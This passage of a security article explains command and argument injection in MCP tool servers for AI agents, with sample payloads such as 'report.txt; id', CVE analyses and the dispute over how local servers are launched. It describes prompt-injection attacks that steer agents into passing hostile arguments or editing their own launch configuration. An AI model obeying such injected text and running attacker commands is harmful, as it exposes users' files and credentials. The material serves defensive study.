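# Command injection in the tool servers that AI agents use

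## How an agent's tool server comes to run system commands

Command injection is a software flaw that lets text meant as data run as part of an operating-system command. It occurs in tool servers, the programs through which AI agents read files, query databases and run utilities, because many of these servers build command lines from text the agent sends.

An agent is a language model inside an application that lets it take actions as well as write text. The model can only produce text, so to look up a file it needs another program and an agreed way to send that program a request. Most applications now make these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). By July 2026, developers were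 downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the AI application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. Inside the host, a separate client manages the connection to each tool server, which offers the tools. One of the protocol's design principles is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", and the introduction to its official TypeScript kit fits a complete weather server into a single file. Public servers range from simple file-system wrappers to integrations with Git and Docker. Git and Docker already have command-line programs, and the shortest way for a server to use one is to run it as a command.

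### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a company keeps its meeting notes in a folder, and someone there has written a tool server with one tool, `find_file`, which looks up a file in the folder and reports its size and date. The exchange below follows the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), with `find_file` in place of its weather example.

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary English, and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts.

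```json
{
  "name": "find_file",
  "description": "Look up a file in the notes folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "filename": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["filename"]
  }
}
```

The host gives these entries to the model along with the user's request. When the user asks how recent the quarterly report is, the model selects `find_file` and writes a value for `filename`. Nobody typed that value. The model composed it from the user's words and from whatever else it had read in the session. The client then puts it into a `tools/call` request (shown here without the metadata that every request also carries):

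```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "find_file",
              "arguments": { "filename": "report.txt" } } }
```

On the server, the request goes to the tool handler, the function that runs when a client calls the tool. A handler is ordinary code and can do whatever any other program on that machine can do. It returns text, which the server sends to the client as the result. The client passes the result to the model, which either answers the user or calls another tool. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that the client show the arguments before sending them, but it leaves the design of the interface to the application.

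The protocol carries a tool name and arguments, not an operating-system command. Whether the server runs a command depends on how the developer wrote the tool's handler.

### Whose machine, whose account

A local server runs on the user's own computer, and the client usually starts it. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the stdio transport, in which the client launches the server as a child process and the two exchange messages, one per line, over the child's standard input and output. These are the text channels that a terminal program uses to read from the keyboard and write to the screen. To use this transport, the client needs a launch configuration, which is a stored command with its arguments, such as `python notes_server.py`.

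A remote server is already running elsewhere. The client sends each message to a single web address as an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists this method and stdio as the two standard transports.

Where a tool server runs determines whose systems and data a bad command can harm. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. On a laptop, that generally means the user's own account, so the server can read or delete anything the user can, including saved login keys. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* explains that a remote server runs on the service provider's infrastructure. It runs under whatever account the provider gave it. A bad command there may well affect the provider's databases and other customers' data, but it does not affect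 the user's laptop.

The two kinds of server also differ in who can send them requests. Over stdio, only the client that started the process can do so. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the security-testing software maker PortSwigger, describes a website's MCP server as "a web API". Such a server accepts requests from any client that can send them, with or without an AI model behind it. Some servers also listen for HTTP requests on the user's own laptop.

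### What a shell does with a string

A program can start another program directly by naming it and supplying a list of arguments, each a separate piece of text. For example, it might start `ls`, the standard Unix program for listing files, with the arguments `-l` and `report.txt`. Nothing interprets the arguments before `ls` receives them.

The alternative is to go through a shell, which is `/bin/sh` on Unix systems and normally `cmd.exe` on Windows. A shell is a program that takes one line of text and works out from it which programs to start and with which arguments. The line is a small program in the shell's own language, and some characters in it act as syntax.

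A semicolon ends one command and begins the next. The *Bash Reference Manual* classes it as a control operator, together with the newline, the ampersand, the vertical bar and a few others. Quotation marks hold characters together, so that a file name with a space in it stays one argument. A dollar sign starts a substitution: the shell replaces `$HOME` with the path of the user's home folder, and it replaces `$(id)` with the output of the program `id`, which it must run first in order to have any output to insert. Backticks do the same. (`id` prints the account that it runs under and changes nothing, which makes it a convenient test command.)

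Putting a value in double quotes stops the shell from treating a semicolon in it as the end of a command, but the shell still interprets dollar signs. *Child process*, part of the manual for the JavaScript runtime Node.js, gives an example with `$HOME` twice inside double quotes. The shell leaves the first one unchanged because a backslash precedes it, but replaces the second. If the value itself contains a double quote, that closes the quotation early, and a semicolon after it can end the command again.

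Programmers can start a shell without meaning to. The Node.js function `exec()`, which looks like the obvious way to run a program, takes a command as a string. *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* explains that the operating system then starts `/bin/sh` and passes it the whole string. The guide calls the function's name misleading because it is "a bash interpreter, not a program launcher". A related function, `execFile()`, takes a program and a list of arguments and starts no shell by default. Python's `subprocess` library starts a shell only if the caller sets `shell=True`. The application is then responsible for quoting, according to the Python documentation that aldwinaldwin (2019) quoted on the language's bug tracker.

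Server authors can have legitimate reasons to use the shell. It expands wildcards such as `*.txt` and redirects output to files, and `execFile()` supports neither. On Windows, `.bat` and `.cmd` scripts won't start without `cmd.exe`, so an author who wants a server to work on every platform may choose the shell for that reason alone.

### The folder search, broken and repaired

A developer in a hurry might write this handler for `find_file`. The `cwd` setting makes the command run inside the notes folder.

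```python
import subprocess

def find_file(filename):
    return subprocess.check_output("ls -l " + filename,
                                   shell=True, cwd="/srv/notes", text=True)
```

A normal call works as the author intended:

```
filename:        report.txt
shell receives:  ls -l report.txt
output:          -rw-r--r-- 1 maria maria 4821 Nov 12 09:14 report.txt
```

A call with a semicolon in the value does something more:

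```
filename:        report.txt; id
shell receives:  ls -l report.txt; id
output:          -rw-r--r-- 1 maria maria 4821 Nov 12 09:14 report.txt
                 uid=1000(maria) gid=1000(maria) groups=1000(maria)
```

The last line of output comes from `id`, a second command that the author did not write. The shell ran it because nothing in the text it received marked where the author's part stopped and the caller's part began. Any other command in place of `id` would also run as maria.

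The standard definition of command injection is *CWE-78*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It describes software that builds a command from outside input without neutralising special elements that could change the command's meaning. The injected command runs with the vulnerable program's privileges, and MITRE notes that the activity may then appear to come from the application or its owner. If the attacker injects the command from another computer, the result is remote code execution (RCE).

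MITRE uses the same number for a different mistake, in which a program accepts an entire command and runs it. The programmer didn't intend to let outsiders influence the command but overlooked a way they could. A launch configuration is an entire command of this kind.

The repair to `find_file` is short. The handler passes a list, and no shell takes part:

```python
def find_file(filename):
    return subprocess.check_output(["ls", "-l", filename],
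                                   cwd="/srv/notes", text=True)
```

Given `report.txt; id`, this version runs `ls` with the whole string, including the semicolon, as a single filename. No such file exists, so `ls` reports an error, and `id` never runs. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely*, guidance for developers of the open-source cloud platform, makes the same change to a function that pings a server. The change also stops wildcards from working. With the old handler, a user could enter `*.txt` and get every text file, because the shell expanded the asterisk. The new one looks for a file literally named `*.txt`.

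### A dash where the semicolon was

A caller can still pass the repaired tool the value `-aR`. Command-line programs conventionally treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option, so `ls` includes hidden files (`-a`) and goes down into every subfolder (`-R`). The caller receives a listing of everything under the notes folder without naming a file. In this attack, called argument injection, the input cannot start a new command, but the program that the handler calls reads it as an option.

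MITRE's *CWE-88* uses nearly the same program to show how easily a careful author can miss this. In its version, the code first checks that the file name contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. This check blocks semicolons, dollar signs and slashes, but it allows `-aR`.

The harm from argument injection depends on the program that the handler calls. With `ls`, the caller learns some file names. Other programs have options that write to a file the caller chooses or start another program. In one real case listed by MITRE, an injected `-exec` option ran arbitrary commands. In another, which involved the email-sending library PHPMailer, a technically valid email address could pass extra options to the mail program. Argument injection can therefore sometimes let a caller run arbitrary commands, as command injection does, even when no shell is involved.

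One fix is to put a bare `--` before the value, as in `["ls", "-l", "--", filename]`, which marks the end of the options. Another is to require that the name begin with a letter or digit. The `--` does not keep the caller inside the folder. `../payroll` has no leading dash or shell character, and `ls` will list it if the folder exists. This is path traversal, a separate flaw that exposes or alters files without running a command.

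### Why "string" stops neither

`find_file` declares its argument as a string, so `report.txt`, `report.txt; id` and `-aR` all satisfy the schema. Type checking would help if the argument were a number, since no number contains a semicolon. But file names, search terms and web addresses are text, and a string type excludes almost no text.

A schema can be stricter than this. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, tool schemas may use any keyword of the JSON Schema 2020-12 standard, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. One of those keywords is `pattern`:

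```json
"filename": { "type": "string",
              "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9._-]*$" }
```

That would reject both hostile values, but also `quarterly report.txt`, because of the space, and any name with an accented letter. Somebody would have to write the pattern and make sure the server enforces it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to "validate all tool inputs" but doesn't define a valid file name. Its weather example declares the location as a plain string, with "City name or zip code" in the description. The description guides the model when it fills in the argument but doesn't block any value.

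No validation pattern is sufficient for some tools. A tool that records a Git commit message has to accept semicolons, quotes and dashes, because people write them. MITRE makes the same point about email subject lines, and therefore treats validation as a supplement to proper quoting or passing arguments separately.

### Where the hostile value comes from

Maria has no reason to send `report.txt; id` to a server on her own laptop, because she could run `id` in a terminal. The flaw matters when someone else can write the value, and that person usually has no direct connection to a local server.

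An attacker may use prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. The text can sit in a web page, a shared document or a database record that the agent opens. Shen and colleagues explain that this works because the model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands it should obey. The shell has a similar problem, since it also receives instructions and data in one stream of text. A programmer can avoid that problem in a handler by passing a list of arguments instead of a shell string, but a language model has no equally dependable way to keep instructions and data apart.

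*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an automated search for flaws in public tool servers, assumes an attacker who controls only some text that the agent processes. The attacker never contacts the server or tampers with a protocol message. The model selects the tool and writes an argument of the correct type, and the client delivers it. Sun and colleagues note that this sometimes fails because the model may select a similar but harmless tool or rewrite a value that looks overtly malicious. Their system had to refine its prompts repeatedly before an attack succeeded.

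The paper also uses two terms from security research. A sink is a program call, such as the call to `subprocess` in `find_file`, that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls its input. A taint-style flaw, such as command injection or path traversal, lets untrusted input reach a sink without an adequate check.

### Flaws, shell tools and malicious servers

Reports of "command execution" in a tool server can refer to situations that have little in common except the outcome. The original `find_file` has a flaw that a one-line change fixes. Its author meant it only to look up files, but it also lets callers run arbitrary system commands.

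Some servers run system commands by design, through a tool with a name like `run_command` and a description stating that it runs any shell command. Coding agents use such tools constantly to run tests or install packages. If a client calls the tool with `id` and `id` runs, the tool has worked as described. The code has no faulty line to correct, so the owner can only restrict what reaches the tool and what the tool can reach. Sun and colleagues exclude tools of this type from their count of vulnerabilities for that reason.

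A malicious server is a different case because its author intends the harm. Its `find_file` tool might be flawless while another part of the program sends the user's login keys to a stranger at startup, so checking how the tool handles arguments would not reveal the theft. The Model Context Protocol guidance treats a malicious payload inside a server as a separate attack from a malicious startup command in a client's configuration, where the server itself may be harmless.

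Some cases fall between these. A tool described as able to "run a Git command" that takes free text is plainly meant to run commands, but only Git commands. If a caller can use a semicolon to run `id` as well, the tool allows more than its author offered, and it seems fairest to call that a flaw. A survey that also counts `run_command` as a flaw will report a much larger problem than one that doesn't.

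### Three views of where the fault lies

One view is that the fault lies in the server code. Programmers were pasting input into shell strings long before agents existed, and most of MITRE's worked examples are web applications and small utilities. GCVE's *CWE 78* reproduces a version of the catalogue entry that now lists AI and machine learning, alongside web servers, as technologies where the weakness often appears. On this view, `find_file` repeats an old mistake that has a known fix.

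Others place the problem earlier, when the client runs the launch configuration. Anyone who can write to that configuration can choose the command, and a well-written handler can't prevent this because the server hasn't started yet. Critics blame the protocol's design, but according to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the stdio transport "itself is not inherently vulnerable".

The remaining view is that the fault lies with the agent, because it passes on strangers' text. The handler on Maria's laptop received its input from her own agent, which is about as trusted a caller as a local program gets, and the input was hostile only because the model had read something hostile. If this view is right, then even after every handler was repaired, a web page could still steer the agent into calling `run_command`, or into deleting files with a tool that works as its author intended.

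## The view that these are ordinary coding errors

If the fault lies in the server code, agents have changed very little. Programmers were making the mistake in `find_file` decades before agents existed, and the well-known fix is to use an argument list instead of a shell string.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examined six serious flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol and found that none needed a new attack technique. It also points out that an attacker needs no language model to exploit the server flaws, which is probably the best argument for the view. If a ten-line script sends the same request in place of the agent, the server still runs the injected `id` command.

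With an argument list, there is no command string to inject into, and Sun and colleagues rank this defence above the others they saw server authors use. A list of permitted values protects a server only if the list is complete, and a check on a file path works only if it comes after every step that changes the path.

### Why tool servers invite the mistake

Many tool servers are wrappers around existing programs. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser report that remote code execution in open-source servers often came from command-line injection in a wrapper around a well-known utility. A wrapper has to turn arguments into a command line, and the quickest way to code this is to join strings.

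A tool's name often doesn't show that it starts a shell. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers, used a language model to sort them by description, and then checked the results manually. Only 5% were classified as tools for running terminal commands. But a tool that uses a shell to save files would count as a file tool, so the share that start a shell may be much higher.

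Developers also tend to assume a cooperative caller. Sun and colleagues describe a server called lanhu-mcp that takes a project number from a web address and puts it into a file path. The developer expected digits, but the code doesn't check for them. This flaw is path traversal rather than command injection, but the assumption is the same. Another server, context-sync, puts a file path in double quotes before passing the string to a shell, which fails if the path itself contains a double quote.

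Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal either problem, because the agent corrects malformed arguments. When Sun and colleagues tried to attack lanhu-mcp, the model turned their hostile value back into a number. With context-sync, it kept escaping the quotation marks, and the attack took seven rounds of rewriting to get through intact. A developer who tests a new server by chatting with an agent will see well-formed values and may reasonably conclude that the handler works.

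Many of these servers may also have been published in haste. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of a public server registry in August 2026, found that the median server had one star on GitHub, where most of this code is public. More than 7,000 servers had none, and only 41% had more than one published version. These figures are consistent with prototypes written in a weekend and put online, but they don't prove that the servers were made that way. The registry's oldest record was only eleven months old, and half of the repositories had received new code within about 16 days of the census, so many developers were still working on their code.

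Finally, few people look at the handler before they install it. Shi and colleagues note that a tool's description and schema don't reveal the code behind them. About 65% of the descriptions they collected state only what the tool does, and 7% include security guidance. A person could read the source of an open-source server, but installation doesn't require it. No one appears to do it for them, either. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers.

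### Two collections of disclosed flaws

Two research groups have tried to find out what goes wrong in practice by collecting CVE records, the entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Both searched for the protocol's name up to February 2026 and had to discard most of the results, because "MCP" also stands for things in chip packaging and the Linux kernel.

Shi and colleagues started with 116 records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs. Two of the researchers reviewed these and kept the 35 that concerned open-source tool servers. The team then searched the repositories of their 100 popular servers. The security advisories there contained no new flaws, but 18 of 147 public bug reports did, bringing the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

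He and colleagues started with 119 records. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108, and 36 of those clearly referred to the protocol in an AI context. They dropped eight that mentioned it only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

| | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the keyword search | 116 | 119 |
| Records kept | 35 | 24 |
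| Added from public bug reports | 18 | 0 |
| Software covered | Servers only | Servers, clients and development kits |
| Command injection | 27 of 53 | 7 of 24 |
| Command injection in servers | 27 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 9 of 53 | 5 of 24 |

The larger collection supports the coding-error view fairly well. Command injection accounts for half of it. Attackers trigger 40 of the 53 flaws when a client calls a tool, which is when the handler runs, and the other 13 arise earlier, while the server is registering its tools with the client.

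The smaller study, by He and colleagues, adds less than its numbers suggest. They trace 18 of their 24 flaws to poor input validation, but that label covers almost any case in which a program mishandles hostile input, including a text pattern that takes too long to evaluate. It also doesn't explain why the programmer left the check out. Of the seven command injections they list, only two are in servers, while three are in clients and two in development kits.

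The groups also disagree about what was in the catalogue. From nearly the same search, Shi and colleagues kept 35 server flaws and He and colleagues kept 11. He and colleagues would have had only 23 even if all twelve records they discarded in their last two steps concerned servers. They probably kept fewer because they required a record's description to mention the protocol in connection with AI, and many descriptions are terse. Two reviewers checked 30 of the exclusions. The paper reports that both approved every one, but also that they agreed 96.7% of the time, which would mean they disagreed about one.

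Neither collection measures prevalence, the share of all servers that have the flaw. Suppose 1,000 servers have ten disclosed flaws between them, and five are command injection. Command injection then makes up half of the disclosed flaws but affects at most one server in 200. The actual gap may be about that large. *Same Name, Different Server* reports a pattern search that flagged command injection in 1.06% of 14,353 servers, or 0.18% after correcting for false alarms.

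Disclosures also depend on what people look for. Command injection is easy to recognise in source code and to demonstrate, so bug hunters have good reason to start there. Sun and colleagues obtained 67 CVE numbers from a single project that searched for only three types of flaw. A few projects like that could change the proportions in the catalogue without any change in the servers.

### What repairs involve

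Shi and colleagues found repairs for 41 of the flaws they studied. In 19 cases the maintainers replaced the dangerous code with a safe implementation, and in 17 they cleaned or filtered the input. Three repairs removed the feature, and two moved it into an isolated environment. The repairs stopped 37 of the 41 flaws from being exploitable, which is a decent but imperfect record for a cure that is supposed to be well known.

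A repair to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, shows how a filter can fall short. The server would fetch any address it received, including pages on its own private network, a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A contributor added a check that allowed only web addresses outside private networks. A user then pointed out that the check was minimal and that attackers could bypass it in all the ways that worked against the project it came from.

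The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that a repair is not usually a one-line patch. But one line was enough to fix `find_file`, and an average is a poor guide to the usual repair because one maintainer's rewrite of a module can outweigh a dozen one-line changes. The paper gives no median, and its average covers every type of flaw in the collection. The figure also supports the paper's own proposal to leave the code alone and put warnings in the tool descriptions.

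Repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. Unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 reports as high priority and eight as low priority. They answered nine without fixing the flaw and ignored three. Shi and colleagues call this response slow and inadequate, which is a little harsh given that more than six in ten reports got prompt attention.

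A fix helps only if it reaches the people who run the server. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data, and that nobody is patching the serious flaws in them. These flaws have a known remedy, but the servers no longer have maintainers to apply it.

### A file path with root rights

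Bytebot is a popular open-source agent, with about 11,000 stars on GitHub. It operates a desktop computer inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Sun and colleagues found a command injection in one of its 16 tools, `computer_write_file`. NVD's *CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026) dates the public record to 21 July 2026 and classifies the weakness as CWE-78, the standard category for command injection.

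The tool takes a destination path and the contents of a file. The contents arrive in Base64, an encoding that uses letters, digits and a few harmless symbols, so they can't contain a semicolon or a quotation mark. The path arrives as plain text. The handler inserts it into shell commands that begin with `sudo`, the Unix program that runs a command with administrator ("root") rights, and passes them to `exec()`. The handler doesn't check the path or escape the characters in it before that call.

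From there the attack works as it did on `find_file`, except that the value must first close a double quote. An injected `id` would run under the server's own account, but the attacker can also put `sudo` in front of it. The handler already relies on `sudo` working unattended, so the attacker's command would run as root. The container limits how much the attacker can damage the host computer, but root rights inside it cover everything the agent keeps there.

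Neither a model nor a person could tell any of this from the tool's description, which mentions only that the tool writes a file.

An argument list would stop the injection here too, but a tool that writes files as root could still overwrite system files unless the handler also restricts where it may write. There may be no fix yet, because OSV's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the same version of the code as both vulnerable and fixed.

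### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Inexperience doesn't explain every case. Anthropic, which created the protocol, also maintains mcp-server-git, which lets agents use the version-control program Git. It is one of a collection of reference implementations that other developers are likely to read as examples. In December 2025, the server received three CVE numbers at once. Cyata, the security company that found the flaws, describes the discovery in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*.

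The simplest of them, CVE-2025-68145, was a missing check. A user could start the server with a `--repository` setting to confine it to one project. Each tool call also carried a repository path, and the server used that path without checking it against the setting. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) rates the flaw medium, at 6.4 out of 10.

CVE-2025-68143 was a flaw in `git_init`, a tool that created a new repository in any folder the server could reach. Together, the two flaws let an attacker turn a folder of login keys into a repository and then have the agent read the keys through Git. The maintainers removed the tool because the server only needs to work on existing repositories, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*.

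CVE-2025-68144 is the one that bears most directly on command injection. Without its type declarations, the code that Cyata published is two lines long:

```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The caller supplies `target`, normally the name of a branch or an earlier version to compare against. He and his colleagues describe this as command injection through the shell and rate its severity as Critical. Their example value contains a semicolon followed by a second command.

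The official record, MITRE's entry for CVE-2025-68144 (2025), contradicts them on both points. GitHub, which issued it, classed the flaw as argument injection and rated it medium, at 6.3. The code supports this classification, because the function passes Git two separate arguments, much like the repaired `find_file`, and no shell reads them. A semicolon would be treated as part of the value, but Git can read a value that starts with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes the comparison to a file. An attacker who supplies that option can overwrite any file the server may write to, usually leaving it empty because most comparisons produce no output.

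GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates the same flaw as high, at 7.1. According to Cyata in SiliconANGLE (2026), the ratings differ because GitHub used version 4.0 of the scoring scale and GitLab used version 3.1. The flaw is not critical on either scale. This affects the results of He and colleagues, who count all three Git flaws as Critical and report that 87.5% of their collection is Critical or High. Using GitHub's ratings for those three would lower the share to 75%. If argument injection counts separately, their collection contains just one command injection in a tool server.

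The fix for `git_diff` rejects any value that starts with a dash, then uses Git to check that the value names something that exists in the repository. The second check is stronger because it doesn't depend on the developer having thought of every dangerous character.

Cyata did use these flaws to run commands, but without the `git_diff` flaw. Its attack uses a Git clean filter, a shell command that Git runs on certain files when someone adds them to a repository. The filter's settings are in an ordinary text file, so the attacker can have the agent edit them with a separate file-writing tool. This could be Anthropic's own filesystem server or a code editor's file-writing feature. The agent creates a repository with `git_init`, uses the other tool to write a filter into its settings, and then calls `git_add`, which makes Git run the command.

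This chain only partly fits the coding-error view. The unchecked repository path was a plain mistake, but the filesystem server wrote a file on request, as it should, and Git ran a filter as designed. A reviewer could read every line of either server without finding a string an attacker could inject into. Cyata therefore advises users to update and also to check which servers they run together.

The case also casts doubt on the average repair time. Cyata first reported the path problem to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report "informative" the next day. Anthropic reopened the report in July after a second one and accepted it in September. Cyata dates the final fix and the CVE numbers to 17 December, nearly six months after its first report. Shi and colleagues measure repair time from the first public report, so they would count almost none of that time.

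The server later turned out to have two more flaws. Before version 2026.1.14, `git_add` accepted files from outside the repository. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27735* attributes this to a function in a Git library that did not check the boundary; the maintainers fixed it by switching to the Git command-line program, which does. This counts against the common advice, which He and colleagues repeat, to prefer a library over a command. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that the maintainers closed another way out of the configured repository in October 2026. Neither of these later flaws is a command injection, so the standard fix for command injection has held up, but keeping a tool inside one folder is evidently harder.

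### Whether AI-written code is to blame

A newer version of the coding-error view blames AI coding assistants, which may reproduce bad habits from old code faster than people can. The best-known figures on this, from Oliveira and Fiser, support opposite conclusions.

Researchers estimated the use of AI across about 19,000 server repositories in two ways. First, they looked for AI bots among the recorded contributors and found them in 8.3% of repositories. This misses people who have an assistant write the code and then submit it under their own names, so the researchers also searched the code for stylistic traits that they associate with AI, such as emoji, decorative boxes, too many comments and excessive error handling. From these traits, they estimated that AI had helped to write at least 20% of the repositories.

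They then looked at 68 repositories in which they had confirmed exploitable flaws by hand:

| Sign of AI use | All repositories | Repositories with confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Stylistic traits | at least 20% (estimate) | 42.6% |
| AI bot among contributors | 8.3% | 3% |

By style, AI-written code looks twice as common among the flawed servers. By contributor records, it looks less than half as common.

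The first comparison is weaker than it seems. The 20% is a cautious minimum drawn from several traits, and the result depends heavily on which trait is used. Of all repositories, 19.3% had emoji in their source files, 23.6% had decorative boxes, and 50.3% had unused imports (references to outside code that the program never uses). Oliveira and Fiser do not specify which traits a flawed repository had to show to count towards the 42.6%. If unused imports were enough, the flawed repositories would show such traits slightly less often than the rest.

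Repository size could produce the same pattern even if AI wrote none of the code. A repository with 200 source files is more likely than one with three to contain an emoji, and also more likely to contain a flaw. The traits aren't specific to AI either. The file with the most extreme error handling in the data, with 14,764 defensive blocks, came from converting an existing web interface into a tool server, which conventional code generators also do.

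The second comparison rests on very few cases, since three per cent of 68 is two repositories. If flawed servers had AI bots at the general rate, a random sample of 68 would contain five or six with bots on average, but about one sample in fourteen would contain two or fewer. In one of the two repositories, bots accounted for five of nearly 14,000 recorded events.

Neither method shows who wrote the faulty line. A repository full of emoji may contain an injection flaw that its owner typed by hand. To show that AI was the cause, researchers would have to compare handlers that do the same job, some written by people and some by models, and count the flaws in each group. The bot figures also stop in October 2025, and coding models have changed a great deal since then.

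### The same mistake by many authors

The obvious objection to the coding-error view is that dozens of unconnected authors have made the same error. A single faulty handler could be explained as its author's mistake, but with this many it makes sense to look for something the authors have in common.

Some developers may have copied the error from a template. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) concerns a starter template for new tool servers. Its sample tool reports which program is using a network port by inserting the port number into a string for `exec()`. The advisory rates this as critical, at 9.3, which looks too high because the code declares the port as a number, and a number can't contain a semicolon. The greater danger is in what developers build from the template. If they keep the structure but replace the port with a file name, their tool will have the same flaw as the original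 `find_file`.

Code generators can spread a flaw in a similar way. Orval generates server code from a specification of a web service, and before version 7.18.0 it copied text from the specification into that code without escaping it. A developer who used it on a hostile specification could end up running an attacker's code even if the code they wrote themselves had no errors.

Large organisations with security teams also repeat one another's mistakes. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a researcher's account of one flaw found in servers from Google, JPMorgan, a French government agency and an Indonesian city, among others. The flaw was server-side request forgery, so it isn't direct evidence about command injection, but it does make inexperience a less convincing explanation.

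He and colleagues go further and blame the protocol, attributing the concentration of familiar flaws to missing security requirements in the specification "rather than isolated developer error". Their own data give this little support. They trace only three of their 24 flaws to gaps in the protocol, and none of the three is a command injection. The current specification also includes an instruction for servers to validate their inputs, though it leaves the details to each server's developer.

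A more modest form of the objection is harder to answer. A misleadingly named function, a careless template and an agent that tidies its arguments during testing all make authors more likely to make the same mistake, whatever the specification requires. Repairing one server doesn't remove these influences on the next author. He and colleagues observe that a fix in a shared development kit reaches every project that updates to it. But server authors write the handlers themselves, so to prevent command injection, the kit's maintainers can at most make the safe way of starting a program the easiest one to find.

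## The dispute over how the protocol starts local servers

The official development kits also contain the code that starts local tool servers, and OX Security considers that code unsafe by design. In its 15 April 2026 report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX calls the problem "an architectural design decision" rather than a coding error and asks Anthropic to take responsibility for the products that inherit it.

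The researchers began with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that lets users add a tool server by entering a command and its arguments. The agent ran any command entered there, even one that didn't start a tool server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, whose software connects agents to tools, and then traced the behaviour to the protocol's official kit, which the adapter uses.

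### A command that runs before it fails

With the Python kit, a client describes a local server like this:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["notes_server.py"])
```

The kit starts that program and expects protocol messages from it. Now suppose the description names a program that isn't a tool server:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="id", args=[])
```

The client can't read the output of `id` as a protocol message, so it reports a failed connection, but `id` has already run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* bases its argument on this sequence and adds that the kit doesn't warn developers who fill these two fields with text from a user.

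The TypeScript kit, at least, doesn't use a shell to start servers. Cantina, another security company, reproduces the code, which passes Node.js a program and a list of arguments with the shell switched off, so a semicolon in either field has no special effect. The kit therefore already follows the advice that fixed `find_file`, but this doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker who can name the program doesn't need to break out of an argument. CSO Online's *RCE by design* quotes OX's objection to user text flowing "directly into a shell execution environment". That objection is wrong about this code, but the practical result is much the same, because the attacker can name a shell as the program.

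OX is concerned with products that let someone other than Maria fill in the fields, through a web form, a network request or a file that an agent can edit. Those products give whoever fills in the fields a way to run commands. As with `find_file`, Maria running her own commands on her own laptop is not the problem. Products built on LangChain's adapter or on FastMCP, a popular framework for tool servers, are exposed in the same way, because both pass the fields to the official code unchanged.

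### Four routes to the launch command

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the attacks into four families.

| Route | How the attacker supplies the command | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Open configuration | The product's settings accept a launch command and run it on the product's server | 8 |
| Bypassed restrictions | The product permits only certain programs, but one of them has an option that runs other commands | 2 |
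| Prompt injection | Text that a coding agent reads makes it add an entry to its own launch configuration | 1 |
| Hidden stdio option | The interface offers only remote servers, but the back end still accepts a launch command | 1 |

OX used argument injection to bypass restrictions in Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents. Windsurf, a code editor that changed its configuration without asking the user, received the only CVE for the prompt-injection route.

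OX's own publications differ on the fourth family. The main post lists marketplaces, the sites where people find tool servers to install. The Hacker News (2026) puts marketplaces and hidden options in a single category, though the two work quite differently. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 marketplaces. Nine published it, GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond. A user who installs such an entry has chosen to run its program, so a hostile entry is a malicious server, and the attacker doesn't have to get a command past the product.

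The number of CVEs also varies by source. The main post announces ten, but its table lists the same CVE identifier for two products, Bisheng and Jaaz. The advisory lists a separate identifier for Jaaz and adds Flowise and LangBot, for a total of twelve. All twelve belong to individual products, and none to the protocol or an official kit.

Agent Zero's settings accept a launch command without a login. LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, requires a login, as does Bisheng, but anybody can register for Bisheng. A company may well trust an employee to add tools to LiteLLM without meaning to let that person run commands on the computer that hosts it.

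### The option that Letta's interface hid

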